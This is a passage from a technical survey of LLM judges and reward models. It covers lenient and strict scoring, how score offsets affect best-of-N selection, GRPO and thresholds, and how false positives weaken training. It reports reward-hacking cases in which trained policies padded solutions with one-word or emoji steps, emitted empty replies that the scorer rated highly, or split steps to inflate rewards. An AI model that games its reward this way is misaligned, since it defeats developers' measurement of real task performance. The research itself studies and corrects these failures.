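LLM judges can also give inflated scores when their prompt includes the earlier conversation about an answer. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays over five rounds, while a second instance gave feedback and scores. The judge's scores climbed well above those of human readers, whose scores fell in the last round. A third instance, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones.

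The judge's inflated scores diverged from the human scores when the author and judge instances saw the same number of earlier rounds. The gap was no longer statistically significant if they saw different numbers, even though one instance had more context. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared context leads both instances to misread the grading criteria in the same way. GPT-4 showed a smaller effect.

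Giving judges more detailed instructions is a less dependable remedy. Thakur and colleagues compared four prompts, ranging from a bare 45-token request to 301 tokens of guidelines and examples. The three best judges agreed with humans slightly more under the longer prompts, but the weaker judges agreed less as the prompts grew.

### Plausible errors and the judge's own ability

Some bad answers are much harder to recognise than others. In the trivia experiment, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing but only 33.9% of those that were incomplete or underspecified. Llama-3 70B rejected 96.6% and 23.3%. One question asked for five Tudor monarchs, and an answer that gave "Edward" instead of "Edward VI" counted as wrong. The judges were given the correct answers, so lack of knowledge can't explain these errors. Either they were lenient about near misses, or they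 applied a looser standard than the annotators did.

Some judges also accept answers that aren't plausible. When the researchers submitted the single word "Sure" as the answer to every question, some judges, notably Llama-2 70B, accepted it many times. The researchers suggest that a judge given an irrelevant answer may evaluate the reference answer instead.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated the difficulty of a problem from the strength of the model answering it. They had 15 models both write and judge solutions to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges saw no reference answers. For each problem and model, the researchers selected four correct and four incorrect solutions where possible, so a judge could not do well just by accepting everything.

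Judges caught fewer errors as the model writing the solutions became stronger. Their true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey, while their true positive rate rose only slightly. If the true positive rate had stayed at 90%, $J$ would have fallen from 0.58 to 0.07, and the verdicts would have carried almost no information about quality.

Stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch, probably because they look more like correct reasoning. A judge's error rate on one model's answers may therefore understate its error rate on answers from that model's successor. Stronger models also fail only on harder problems, but that can't be the main reason their mistakes are harder to catch, because Zhou and colleagues found no clear relationship between problem difficulty and the true negative rate.

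A judge that can't solve a problem may instead become too strict. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges rejected more correct solutions as problems became harder, from 0.6% in the easiest quarter of the problems to 49.0% in the hardest. A judge that solves a problem wrongly will disagree with a right answer, so Zhou and colleagues looked for mistakes in the judges' own working when the judges rejected correct solutions.

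Models that solve more problems are generally better judges, but how much better depends on the difficulty of the problems. Judging improved steadily with solving ability on medium problems, changed little on easy ones, and improved on hard ones only past a certain level of ability. Jain and colleagues rated Gemini 2.5 Pro excellent at writing feedback, but its $d'$, a measure of how well a judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones, was about the same as a typical judge's.

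### How training moves the scores

Jain and colleagues use "agreeableness" to mean a high true positive rate combined with a low true negative rate. The term suggests that training on human approval makes models reluctant to criticise, but their study did not test any cause. A direct test would compare the same model's verdicts before and after such training. The available evidence is narrower and covers only how further training changes a judge's scores.

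Training an LLM judge on its own feedback can raise the scores it gives. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a version of Llama-3-8B trained this way. The model answered prompts, scored its answers out of 5, and then compared pairs of its own assessments to decide which was more accurate. Training made the winning assessments more likely. When two assessments gave different scores, the one with the higher score won 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second.

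After two rounds the mean score had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7. The answers in this test always came from the original Llama-3-8B, so better answers can't account for the rise. The model favoured assessments with high scores, and training on those assessments made it give even higher scores. Its ranking of answers didn't get worse, and its agreement with GPT-4 on pairs of answers rose from 51% to 55%, where chance is 50%. But most scores were now close to the maximum, which left less room to give better answers higher scores.

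*RewardVerse* found that its untrained video scorer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave ratings that were 0.77 points too high on average. Among the 16 dimensions of quality, the excess was largest for pacing (1.68 points), consistency (1.64) and character (1.48). The researchers suggest from this that the model misses faults that develop over time. The figures for individual dimensions are uncertain because each is based on only 15 videos.

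How the score was read also mattered. Without a rubric, the model's written scores averaged 4.75, 1.10 points too high, and it gave the two videos different scores in only 58 of 240 pairs. The researchers averaged the ratings 1 to 5, weighting each by the probability that the model gave it. This reduced the excess to 0.55 points and produced different scores for the two videos in 239 pairs. The model had information about quality that was mostly missing from its written scores.

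The researchers then trained the scorer on 480 pairs of videos with human ratings. An untrained version that also wrote a new rubric for each request gave scores that were 0.61 points too high, and training cut this bias to 0.16 points. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.24 to 0.51, so the scorer also became better at telling videos apart. But the absolute size of the bias fell on only 10 of the 16 dimensions.

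The training targeted differences between scores, so it did not correct the average directly, but it nearly tripled the spread of the scores. The untrained scorer averaged about 4.3 on a scale that ends at 5, so most of the extra spread had to go downwards. This probably explains much of the fall in the average.

### Scorers that err by rejecting

Some capable language models are too strict. On a larger set of videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave scores 0.40 points lower than human raters did without a rubric and 0.58 points lower with one, although the rubric improved its correlation with their ratings. This is evidence against the idea that general training makes every judge lenient. JudgeLM's low $P_+$ shows that a model built for judging can also be strict.

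Rule-based checkers, which compare an answer with a reference by fixed rules, mostly err by rejecting correct answers. This happens when a correct answer has an unexpected form, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2". In an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, in which the rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

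AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, rejected 39.2% of good answers but accepted only 2.0% of bad ones. The bad answers were artificially corrupted solutions, which may be easier to detect than a model's natural mistakes.

However, fixed rules can also accept wrong answers. A checker that requires a match rejects any answer it doesn't recognise, but a faulty program can pass its unit tests if they don't cover the cases where it fails. For MBPP, a set of programming problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the sampled programs that a more extensive set rejected, though inspection showed that only about half of these were wrong.

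## When a raised score changes the policy and when it cancels

If a lenient scorer raises the score of every answer to a prompt by the same amount, best-of-N sampling selects the same answers and reinforcement learning has the same optimal policy. The increase matters when a system compares the score with a value that did not rise with it, such as a fixed threshold, or when an answer can receive the increase more than once.

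### Offsets that cancel

Suppose the scorer outputs $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$, where $f(x)$ can be constant or vary with the prompt $x$, but does not depend on the answer $y$.

Under the KL-penalised objective, every policy's average reward on prompt $x$ rises by $f(x)$ and the penalty stays the same, so the best policy is still the best. The exact solution shows this directly, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the total:

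$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)+f(x))/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y')+f(x))/\beta}} \;=\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

In GRPO, the group's mean rises by $f(x)$ too, and the standard deviation $s$ does not change:

$$A_i' = \frac{(r_i+f(x)) - (\bar r + f(x))}{s} = A_i$$

In best-of-N sampling, adding the same number to N scores leaves the highest one highest.

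The same holds when a developer adds several rewards with fixed weights. Offsets $f_1(x)$ and $f_2(x)$ in two rewards with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ shift the sum by $w_1f_1(x)+w_2f_2(x)$, which again depends only on the prompt.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) treats all rewards that differ only by such an $f(x)$ as one equivalence class, and proves that each class contains exactly one reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) extends the result to training that rewards randomness in the policy instead of penalising distance from a reference model. It also shows that $f(x)$ does not affect the predicted ranking of any number of answers to one prompt, just as it does not for pairs. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows more generally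 that data often determine a reward only partly, and that whether this matters depends on whether the remaining ambiguity affects what the reward is later used for.

The proofs require every answer's score to rise by the same amount. On a scale capped at 5, adding 0.8 to ratings of 4.1 and 4.6 gives 4.9 and 5.0, so the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. False positives also break the condition because they raise the scores of some bad answers and not others, so subtracting a constant can't correct them.

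The table shows which uses are sensitive to an offset.

| Use of the scores | Same offset for all prompts | Offset that varies by prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Best of N answers to one prompt | Cancels | Cancels |
| GRPO advantages | Cancels | Cancels |
| Optimum of the KL-penalised objective | Cancels | Cancels |
| Best answers across all prompts | Cancels | Acts |
| Baseline shared across prompts | Cancels | Adds noise |
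| Fixed threshold or constraint | Acts | Acts |
| Product of rewards | Acts | Acts |
| Fixed zero for failed answers | Acts | Acts |
| Sum over a varying number of steps | Acts | Acts |

### Thresholds, constraints and products

Suppose a developer filters training data by keeping every answer that scores above 0.7, and four answers deserve 0.8, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.3. With accurate scores, the developer keeps one answer. If every score is 0.2 too high, the scores become 1.0, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.5, and the developer keeps three. Best-of-four sampling would choose the same answer from either set of scores.

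If the offset varies by prompt, it also changes the mix of prompts in the data, because more answers pass the threshold on prompts with inflated scores. Selecting the highest-scoring answers across all prompts, without a threshold, has the same problem. A uniform offset doesn't change that selection, but if all the answers to one prompt score too high, they can displace answers to other prompts.

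A raised score makes a constraint easier to meet, just as it does a threshold. Suppose a developer maximises helpfulness on condition that the average safety score is at least 0.9. If the safety scorer rates every response 0.1 too high, a policy with a true average of 0.8 meets the condition. The developer can enforce the condition by adding the safety score to the reward, with a weight that rises while the measured average is below 0.9. The offset cancels at any given weight, but it makes the weight stop rising too early.

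Multiplying rewards turns an offset into a preference. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares two ways of discouraging long answers, adding a length term $S$ to the task reward $R$ or multiplying $R$ by it. Adding the term lowered the task reward at every weight tested, whereas multiplying allowed steady improvement. But multiplication depends on the zero point of $R$:

$$(R + c)\,S = RS + cS$$

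When the task reward $R$ is multiplied by a length term $S$, raising $R$ by $c$ adds $cS$ to the total reward. Suppose a long answer has $R = 0.7$ and $S = 0.5$, and a short one has $R = 0.3$ and $S = 1$. The long answer wins by 0.35 to 0.30. If the scorer adds 0.2 to both task rewards, the short answer wins by 0.50 to 0.45.

### Baselines shared across prompts

GRPO compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt, but some algorithms subtract one average for a whole batch of prompts. Suppose two prompts each have a weak answer that deserves a 2 and a strong one that deserves a 4, and the scorer adds 3 to both scores on the second prompt. The four scores are then 2, 4, 5 and 7, and their average is 4.5. The strong answer to the first prompt gets an advantage of −0.5 and the weak answer to the second gets +0.5, so training makes the strong answer less likely and the weak one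 more likely. Subtracting each prompt's own average would give every weak answer −1 and every strong answer +1.

Over many samples the error averages out. If $b$ is the unwanted amount left in every advantage on a prompt, its expected contribution to the update is

$$b\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y\mid x) = 0$$

because the probabilities always sum to one. With only a few samples per prompt, however, the extra push goes to whichever answers the policy happened to write. The offset then adds noise to training without changing its average direction.

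### Failed answers with a fixed score

Training systems often give zero to an answer that breaks the required format or exceeds the length limit, so the scorer's offset applies only to the other answers in the group. The example below shows three answers to one prompt, with advantages not yet divided by the standard deviation.

| | Good answer | Weak answer | Cut-off answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate scores | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
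| Advantage | +0.33 | −0.07 | −0.27 |
| Scores 0.5 too high | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Advantage | +0.50 | +0.10 | −0.60 |
| Scores 0.5 too low | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Advantage | +0.17 | −0.23 | +0.07 |

A Bradley–Terry reward model has no natural zero, so problems can arise if a developer mixes its raw scores with a fixed zero for failures, such as a cut-off answer. If the raw scores are inflated, training can make a weak answer more likely simply because it finished, and if they are deflated, training can reward the cut-off answer.

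A penalty for cut-off answers can still be useful. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cliff* that ordinary GRPO almost always gives such answers a score of zero and a negative advantage, which discourages the policy from writing ever longer answers. Their method, also called Cliff, uses a teacher model to find the first mistake in a wrong answer and gives the tokens before it a higher advantage than those after it. An unfinished answer may contain no mistake yet and could earn credit for its whole length, so Cliff treats cut-off answers as wrong from the first token.

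### Scores that add up over steps

The clearest harm from an offset comes when training adds up a process reward model's scores. If each of $T$ steps scores $c$ too high, the total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t + c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t + cT$$

If the user sums the step scores, the excess grows with the number of steps in the answer. With an excess of 0.2 per step, a five-step solution gains 1.0 and a ten-step solution gains 2.0, so the excess alone gives the longer one a 1.0 advantage. If the user takes the mean or minimum of the step scores instead, the excess is 0.2 for both solutions and cancels.

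Summing step scores can favor longer responses even when the scorer is perfectly calibrated. Most process reward models output a probability between 0 and 1, so a step that is almost certainly wrong, with a score of 0.1, still raises the total, while stopping adds nothing. For the sum to be neutral about length, an extra step that contributes nothing should score zero, but a probability of correctness doesn't guarantee this. Positive-score bias makes the problem worse by raising each step's score.

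### Agents that prolonged or ended their episodes

Researchers had seen this problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. In one family of methods, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that an action came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises with $D$. Two common rewards are $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and $\log D$, which is never positive.

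Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced a bias in both to the implicit reward of zero after an episode ends. If every action earns a positive reward, the agent can collect more by putting off finishing the task. When every reward is negative, it does better by ending the episode quickly, whether or not it has done the task.

In their smallest example, an expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The step back earns about zero because the expert never takes it. With natural logarithms, the step from 1 to 2 earns 0.69 and the final step earns 1.10. If rewards are discounted by 1% per step, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The discriminator correctly identifies the step back as unnecessary, but the agent still gains from it because it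 can then repeat the step from 1 to 2.

Researchers isolated the effect of the offset in an experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by fixing the discriminator's output at 0.5. Every action then earned the same positive reward, so the reward carried no information about the expert. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score, because the task is mostly to stay upright. On a robot-arm task that required speed, the always-positive reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

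Their remedy was to let the discriminator learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, so that ending an episode has its own value. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, found that this method settled on poor policies in their tests when episodes could end in failure as well as success, for instance when the agent could open the wrong door or walk into lava. The learned reward treats all endings alike.

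They proposed a "neutral" reward that can take either sign, $\log D - \log(1-D)$. In an idealised case where expert actions earn $+R$ and all others earn $-R$, each pass around a loop gains and loses the same amount, so finishing the task always earns more. If other actions earned zero instead, looping would earn more than finishing whenever the discount factor, the weight on each reward relative to the one before it, exceeded 0.618. In practice, the discount factor is close to 1.

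A reward that can take either sign can still be biased on average. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that this formula, the log-odds of $D$, gives mostly negative rewards early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises an unskilled agent, so agents learned to quit early. A process reward model's log-odds have the opposite bias. If the model has learned PRM800K's base rate exactly, a step with no evidence either way has log-odds of +1.00, so adding up log-odds would still reward uninformative steps.

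### Policies that padded their solutions

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found the same behaviour in language models. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, adding the sum of a process reward model's step scores to the reward for a correct final answer. The policy learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and eventually steps of a single word or emoji.

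In one example, "Understand pattern" scored 0.98 and "Solve" scored 0.93, while later steps such as "nothing" scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total was 146.42, although a correct final answer was worth only 5. Even low scores for meaningless steps add up, and 42 steps at 0.12 each are worth as much as a correct answer.

The researchers proposed two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score and caps the result at zero:

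$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

With $\eta = 0.8$, for example, a step that scores 0.95 earns 0 and one that scores 0.5 earns −0.3. Padding can no longer raise the total reward, and poor padding lowers it. Since no step can now earn a positive reward, the imitation-learning results suggest that the policy may write too few steps. The separate reward for a correct answer works against this.

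Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets nothing. Over a solution with $K$ steps, the terms cancel in pairs:

$$(r_1-r_2)+(r_2-r_3)+\dots+(r_{K-2}-r_{K-1})+r_{K-1} = r_1$$

The total equals the first step's score, which is at most 1 however long the solution is. An excess of 0.2 on every step therefore adds only 0.2 to the total. The sum from any later step $k$ onwards is likewise $r_k$, so padding after that step earns it no extra credit. The last step gets no process reward, so an inflated scorer still favours a step that continues the solution over one that finishes it, but by at most one step's score.

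The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set, first when the model always picks its most likely next token and then when it samples.

| Reward | Most likely token | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correct final answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Plus summed step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Plus normalised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66% | 27.14% |
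| Plus normalised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| Plus Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Plus Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Plus Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Summing raw scores left the model far worse than before training, and normalising them only delayed the collapse. Clip and Delta prevented it, but the process rewards then added little. Compared with rewarding the final answer alone, the combination changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.42 and +0.86 points across the six models tested when they always chose the most likely token. The gains with sampling were mostly larger, between 0.41 and 1.84 points.

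Simpler corrections did not always work. Gao and colleagues repeated the last sentence of a correct solution. With enough repetitions, the padded version scored higher than the original even when they averaged the score over all steps, because adding a step that scores above the average raises it. Padded solutions also scored higher under a constant penalty per step.

### Corrections that produced too few steps

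Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blamed the sum itself and replaced it with a minimum. Their method, PURE, values a solution by its worst step. Steps up to and including the worst one get its score as their return, and later steps get zero. In practice they use a smooth version that multiplies each step's score by a weight, with the largest weights on the lowest scores:

$$r_i^{*} = w_i\,r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}$$

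Here $\tau$, set to 0.1, controls how closely the weighted sum follows the minimum. Adding $c$ to every step's score leaves the weights unchanged. Because the weights sum to one, the total rises by $c$ regardless of the solution's length.

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the sum of process rewards, training collapsed at step 25. By training step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. The process reward model scored planning steps much higher than attempts at a solution, and the policy learned to plan without solving anything. Training on the minimum process reward instead brought the model to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on verified final answers. Using process rewards for every problem and also verified answers for a tenth of them gave 53.3%.

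PURE also shows that subtracting an average reward can favor solutions with fewer steps. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average reward per step in the other solutions from every step's reward. If a two-step solution and a six-step solution each have a total reward of 0.6 and the average is 0.1 per step, the two-step solution keeps 0.4 and the six-step solution keeps nothing. The policy eventually wrote its entire solution as one very long step. The researchers avoided this with a baseline that does not depend on the number of steps in the answer.

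Subtracting the average reward from each step can be the right correction when step rewards are added up. *ProRL* (2026) trains a recommender system that builds a path of suggestions and receives a reward at each step. When average rewards were positive, the system quickly settled on paths of the maximum length, about ten steps. Subtracting the estimated average step reward removed the incentive to lengthen paths, because it offset the growth in the sum from each added step. PURE's total does not grow with length, so the same subtraction penalizes every extra step.

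Using the minimum step score did not protect PURE from every failure. With process rewards alone, at around training step 270 the policy began to produce empty replies or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you". The scorer gave these replies high scores because it processes text from left to right and can't detect that no solution will follow. This is a false positive on the first step, so combining the step scores differently can't correct it.

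### Changing what counts as a step

A policy can also exploit an average by splitting its work into more steps. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward that gave 60% of its weight to the scorer's final verdict and 40% to the share of steps the scorer marked correct. A solution that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with simple additions split into several operations. The extra steps reduce the effect of a mistake, because one wrong step in 19 leaves 94.7% of the steps correct and one in 39 leaves 97.4%. This raises the reward by only 0.011, but when all the answers in a group get the same verdict, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn small differences into large advantages. This reward performed worst of the four the paper compared.

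Another of the four caused the opposite change. It gave each correct step a reward of 1 divided by the number of steps in the solution, then subtracted the average over all steps in the group. Suppose one correct solution has a single step and another has ten. The first gets one reward of 1.0 and the second gets ten rewards of 0.1, so both total 1.0. The average over the eleven steps is 2/11, or about 0.18. After this average is subtracted from each step, the one-step solution totals +0.82 and the ten-step solution totals −0.82. The policy learned to put its whole solution into one step, for the same reason as in PURE.

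Methods that give credit up to the first mistake have a similar weakness. In *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), the policy learned to split a large faulty step into many smaller ones, which moved much of its content into the rewarded part before the error. Leaving a short stretch before the error unrewarded greatly reduced the number of steps and improved performance. Cliff counts tokens instead of steps, but strong credit for the correct part still lengthened answers. Han and colleagues measured an average length of 1,959 tokens and an accuracy of 64.0% when that part got the same credit (before recentring) as a correct answer, compared with 1,506 tokens and 65.7% when it got no extra credit.

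## How wrongly accepted answers steer selection and training

A false positive can rank a bad answer above good ones, whereas a uniform offset doesn't change the ranking. When a developer selects among samples, false positives limit how much extra samples help. In training, the damage depends mostly on whether the policy can learn to produce the answers the scorer wrongly accepts.

### A ceiling on best-of-N selection

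Suppose a scorer can only accept or reject. A developer draws N answers to a prompt and picks one of the accepted answers at random. Let $p$ be the share of good answers and $a$ the false positive rate, and suppose the scorer accepts every good answer. Of all the answers drawn, a share $p$ are good and accepted, and a share $(1-p)a$ are bad and accepted. As N grows, the chance of picking a good answer approaches

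$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)a}$$

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* proves that the success rate cannot exceed the share of accepted answers that are good, however many samples the developer draws. If 30% of answers are good and the scorer accepts all of them along with 60% of the bad ones, the limit is 0.3/0.72, or 42%. If it accepts only 30% of the bad ones, the limit is 59%. Drawing more samples doesn't raise the limit because accepted good and bad answers increase in the same proportion.

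False negatives alone don't limit how accurate selection can become. If the scorer never accepts a bad answer, the developer needs only one accepted answer and will get one with enough samples. The table applies the paper's formula to a prompt with 30% good answers. If the scorer rejects every sample, the developer picks one at random.

| Samples | Accepts 60% of bad answers | Accepts 30% of bad answers | Rejects 60% of good answers |
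|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 41% | 55% | 52% |
| 16 | 42% | 59% | 90% |
| 64 | 42% | 59% | almost 100% |

The scorer that accepts 60% of bad answers and the one that rejects 60% of good answers both have a J of 0.4, so J does not determine the ceiling. For a scorer that makes both kinds of error, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an accepted answer is good:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

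Halving the true positive rate therefore lowers the ceiling exactly as much as doubling the false positive rate. If the scorer accepts 30% of bad answers and half of the good ones, the ceiling falls from 59% back to 42%. The paper's claim that false negatives merely slow progress holds only when there are no false positives.

Qwen-PRM-7B and GenPRM-7B both have a J of 0.26 on PRMBench, but TPR/FPR is 1.4 for Qwen-PRM-7B and 2.0 for the stricter GenPRM-7B. If these step-level rates also held for whole answers, the ceilings at a base rate of 30% would be 37% and 46%, respectively.

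The theorem applies to a single prompt with fixed error rates and independent samples. Over a mixed set of prompts, the average ceiling is lower than the ceiling calculated from the average base rate. If 60% of the answers are good on half of the prompts and none are good on the rest, a scorer that accepts 60% of bad answers has an average ceiling of 36%. The ceiling would be 42% if every prompt had a base rate of 30%.

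False positives also matter less when the number of samples, N, is small. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) lets the error rates vary between tasks and compares a scorer with one that has the same true positive rates but no false positives. False positives lower the success rate by at most N times their average rate. If that rate is 1%, the loss with four samples is at most four percentage points. If it is 60%, the bound for two samples is 120 points, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 100.

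### Graded scores

With graded scores, best-of-N acts like a threshold that rises with N, since the highest-scoring of 100 answers usually comes from the top few percent of scores. The ceiling then depends on TPR/FPR among the highest scores, and error rates at an ordinary threshold such as 0.5 may predict it poorly.

If the scores of good and bad answers follow normal distributions with equal variance, as is usually assumed, TPR/FPR grows without limit as the threshold rises, and the share of accepted answers that are good approaches 100%. For a scorer with Qwen-PRM-7B's $d'$ of 1.18, a threshold that passes only 1% of bad answers passes about 12.6% of good ones. If 30% of all answers are good, 84% of the accepted answers are good at that threshold. Even a very lenient scorer can therefore select well if its scores still separate good answers from bad ones at the top of the range.

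Real scores may rank answers less reliably. When many answers tie at the top of the scale, choosing among them is the same as choosing among accepted answers. When a few bad answers outscore nearly all the good ones, a larger sample is more likely to include one of them, so success can fall as N grows. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that achievable accuracy depends on the scorer's behaviour near a false positive rate of zero, which tests with few samples cannot reveal. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that the shortfall depends on how well the generator's samples cover the good answers.

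The best-of-N experiments in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* use a weighted vote, so they don't test its theorem directly. The vote adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and selects the answer with the highest total. Raising every score by the same amount can therefore change the winner. Suppose three solutions with the same answer score 0.2 each, and a single solution with another answer scores 0.9. The single solution wins 0.9 to 0.6, but if every score rises by 0.2, it loses 1.1 to 1.2. A more lenient scorer brings the result closer to a plain majority vote.

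### Why random errors shrink the training signal

In reinforcement learning, the effect of false positives depends on the average reward that good and bad answers earn. Let $c$ be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and let the reward $r$ be 1 if the scorer accepts the answer and 0 if not. Bad answers earn FPR on average and good ones earn TPR, which is FPR + J. If the error rates are the same for all good answers and for all bad ones,

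$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid c] = \text{FPR} + J\,c$$

When a share $p$ of the policy's answers to a prompt are good, the average reward is $\text{FPR}+Jp$. Subtracting it, as a group baseline does, leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[r] = J\,(c-p)$$

An accurate scorer would give $c-p$. The false positive rate cancels because it is a uniform offset, leaving the correct signal multiplied by J. The typical judge of student feedback has a J of 0.21, so about a fifth of the signal remains. Noise-corrected rewards, which use measured error rates to rescale the signal, start from the same equation.

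GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in a large group the average advantage of good answers then exceeds that of bad ones by

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = \text{FPR}+Jp$$

where $q$ is the share of answers that the scorer accepts. With 30% good answers, the gap is 2.18 for an accurate scorer and 0.54 for the student-feedback judge, about a quarter as large.

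In Rad and colleagues' model, probability shifts towards good answers if J is positive, drifts without direction if J is zero, and shifts towards bad answers if J is negative. As long as J is positive, the policy eventually reaches the same accuracy as it would with an accurate scorer, but more slowly. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

This conclusion depends on training without a KL penalty. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the odds of a good answer by $e^{J/\beta}$, compared with $e^{1/\beta}$ for an error-free scorer, so random errors have the same effect as a stronger penalty. If $\beta=0.5$ and 30% of answers are good at the start, an error-free scorer would raise that share to 76%. A scorer with a J of 0.21 would raise it to only 39%, and longer training would not close the gap.

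Rad and colleagues tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, using GRPO with no KL penalty. They scored the programs with unit tests, which they treated as accurate, and randomly flipped the verdicts at chosen rates. The table shows the share of 594 validation problems that the policy solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

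| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results match the predicted directions, including the collapse when J is only slightly below zero. Training stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy policies still behind, so the results do not show that noisy runs eventually catch up.

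### How much random error training tolerates

Some policies learn from very noisy rewards, but others fail. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for all answers to 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions, although J was then 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

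Gains by Qwen models on MATH-500 are weak evidence that the reward was informative. In another experiment the survey covers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the benchmark from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped, but the model could reconstruct more than half of the benchmark's problems from their opening parts, which suggests it saw them in training. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

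The pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and rewarded each program for the share of three unit tests it passed. When they reversed the test results for a whole group of answers at once, the average validation reward near the end of training stayed within a point of the clean runs' 0.890 at error rates up to 20%. It was two points lower at 30% and fell substantially at 40%. Larger losses are possible because each setting had only 3 to 6 runs. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

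Reversing single answers did more damage than reversing whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, the final reward was 0.883 when whole groups were wrong, 0.863 when single answers were wrong and 0.852 when single test results were wrong, compared with 0.884 without errors. Reversing a whole group reverses every advantage in it. At a 10% error rate, the average advantage is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of its correct value, and the updates from all other groups are exactly right. Single errors instead change which answers rank highest within a group. However, the runs with single errors used only two seeds.

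In these experiments, Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the policy could not learn to cause them. This differs importantly from a real LLM judge, which tends to make the same mistake whenever it sees the same kind of answer.

### False positives that a policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and as systematic if it also depends on other features of the prompt or answer. The rate of random errors stays constant during training, but a systematic false positive can become more common because the policy earns reward each time it writes an answer with the feature that triggers the error.

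To compare the two, they added one kind of error at a time to an exact checker for sums of decimal numbers. The policies were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which initially answered about 21% and 16% of problems correctly. The table shows accuracy on new problems after training.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
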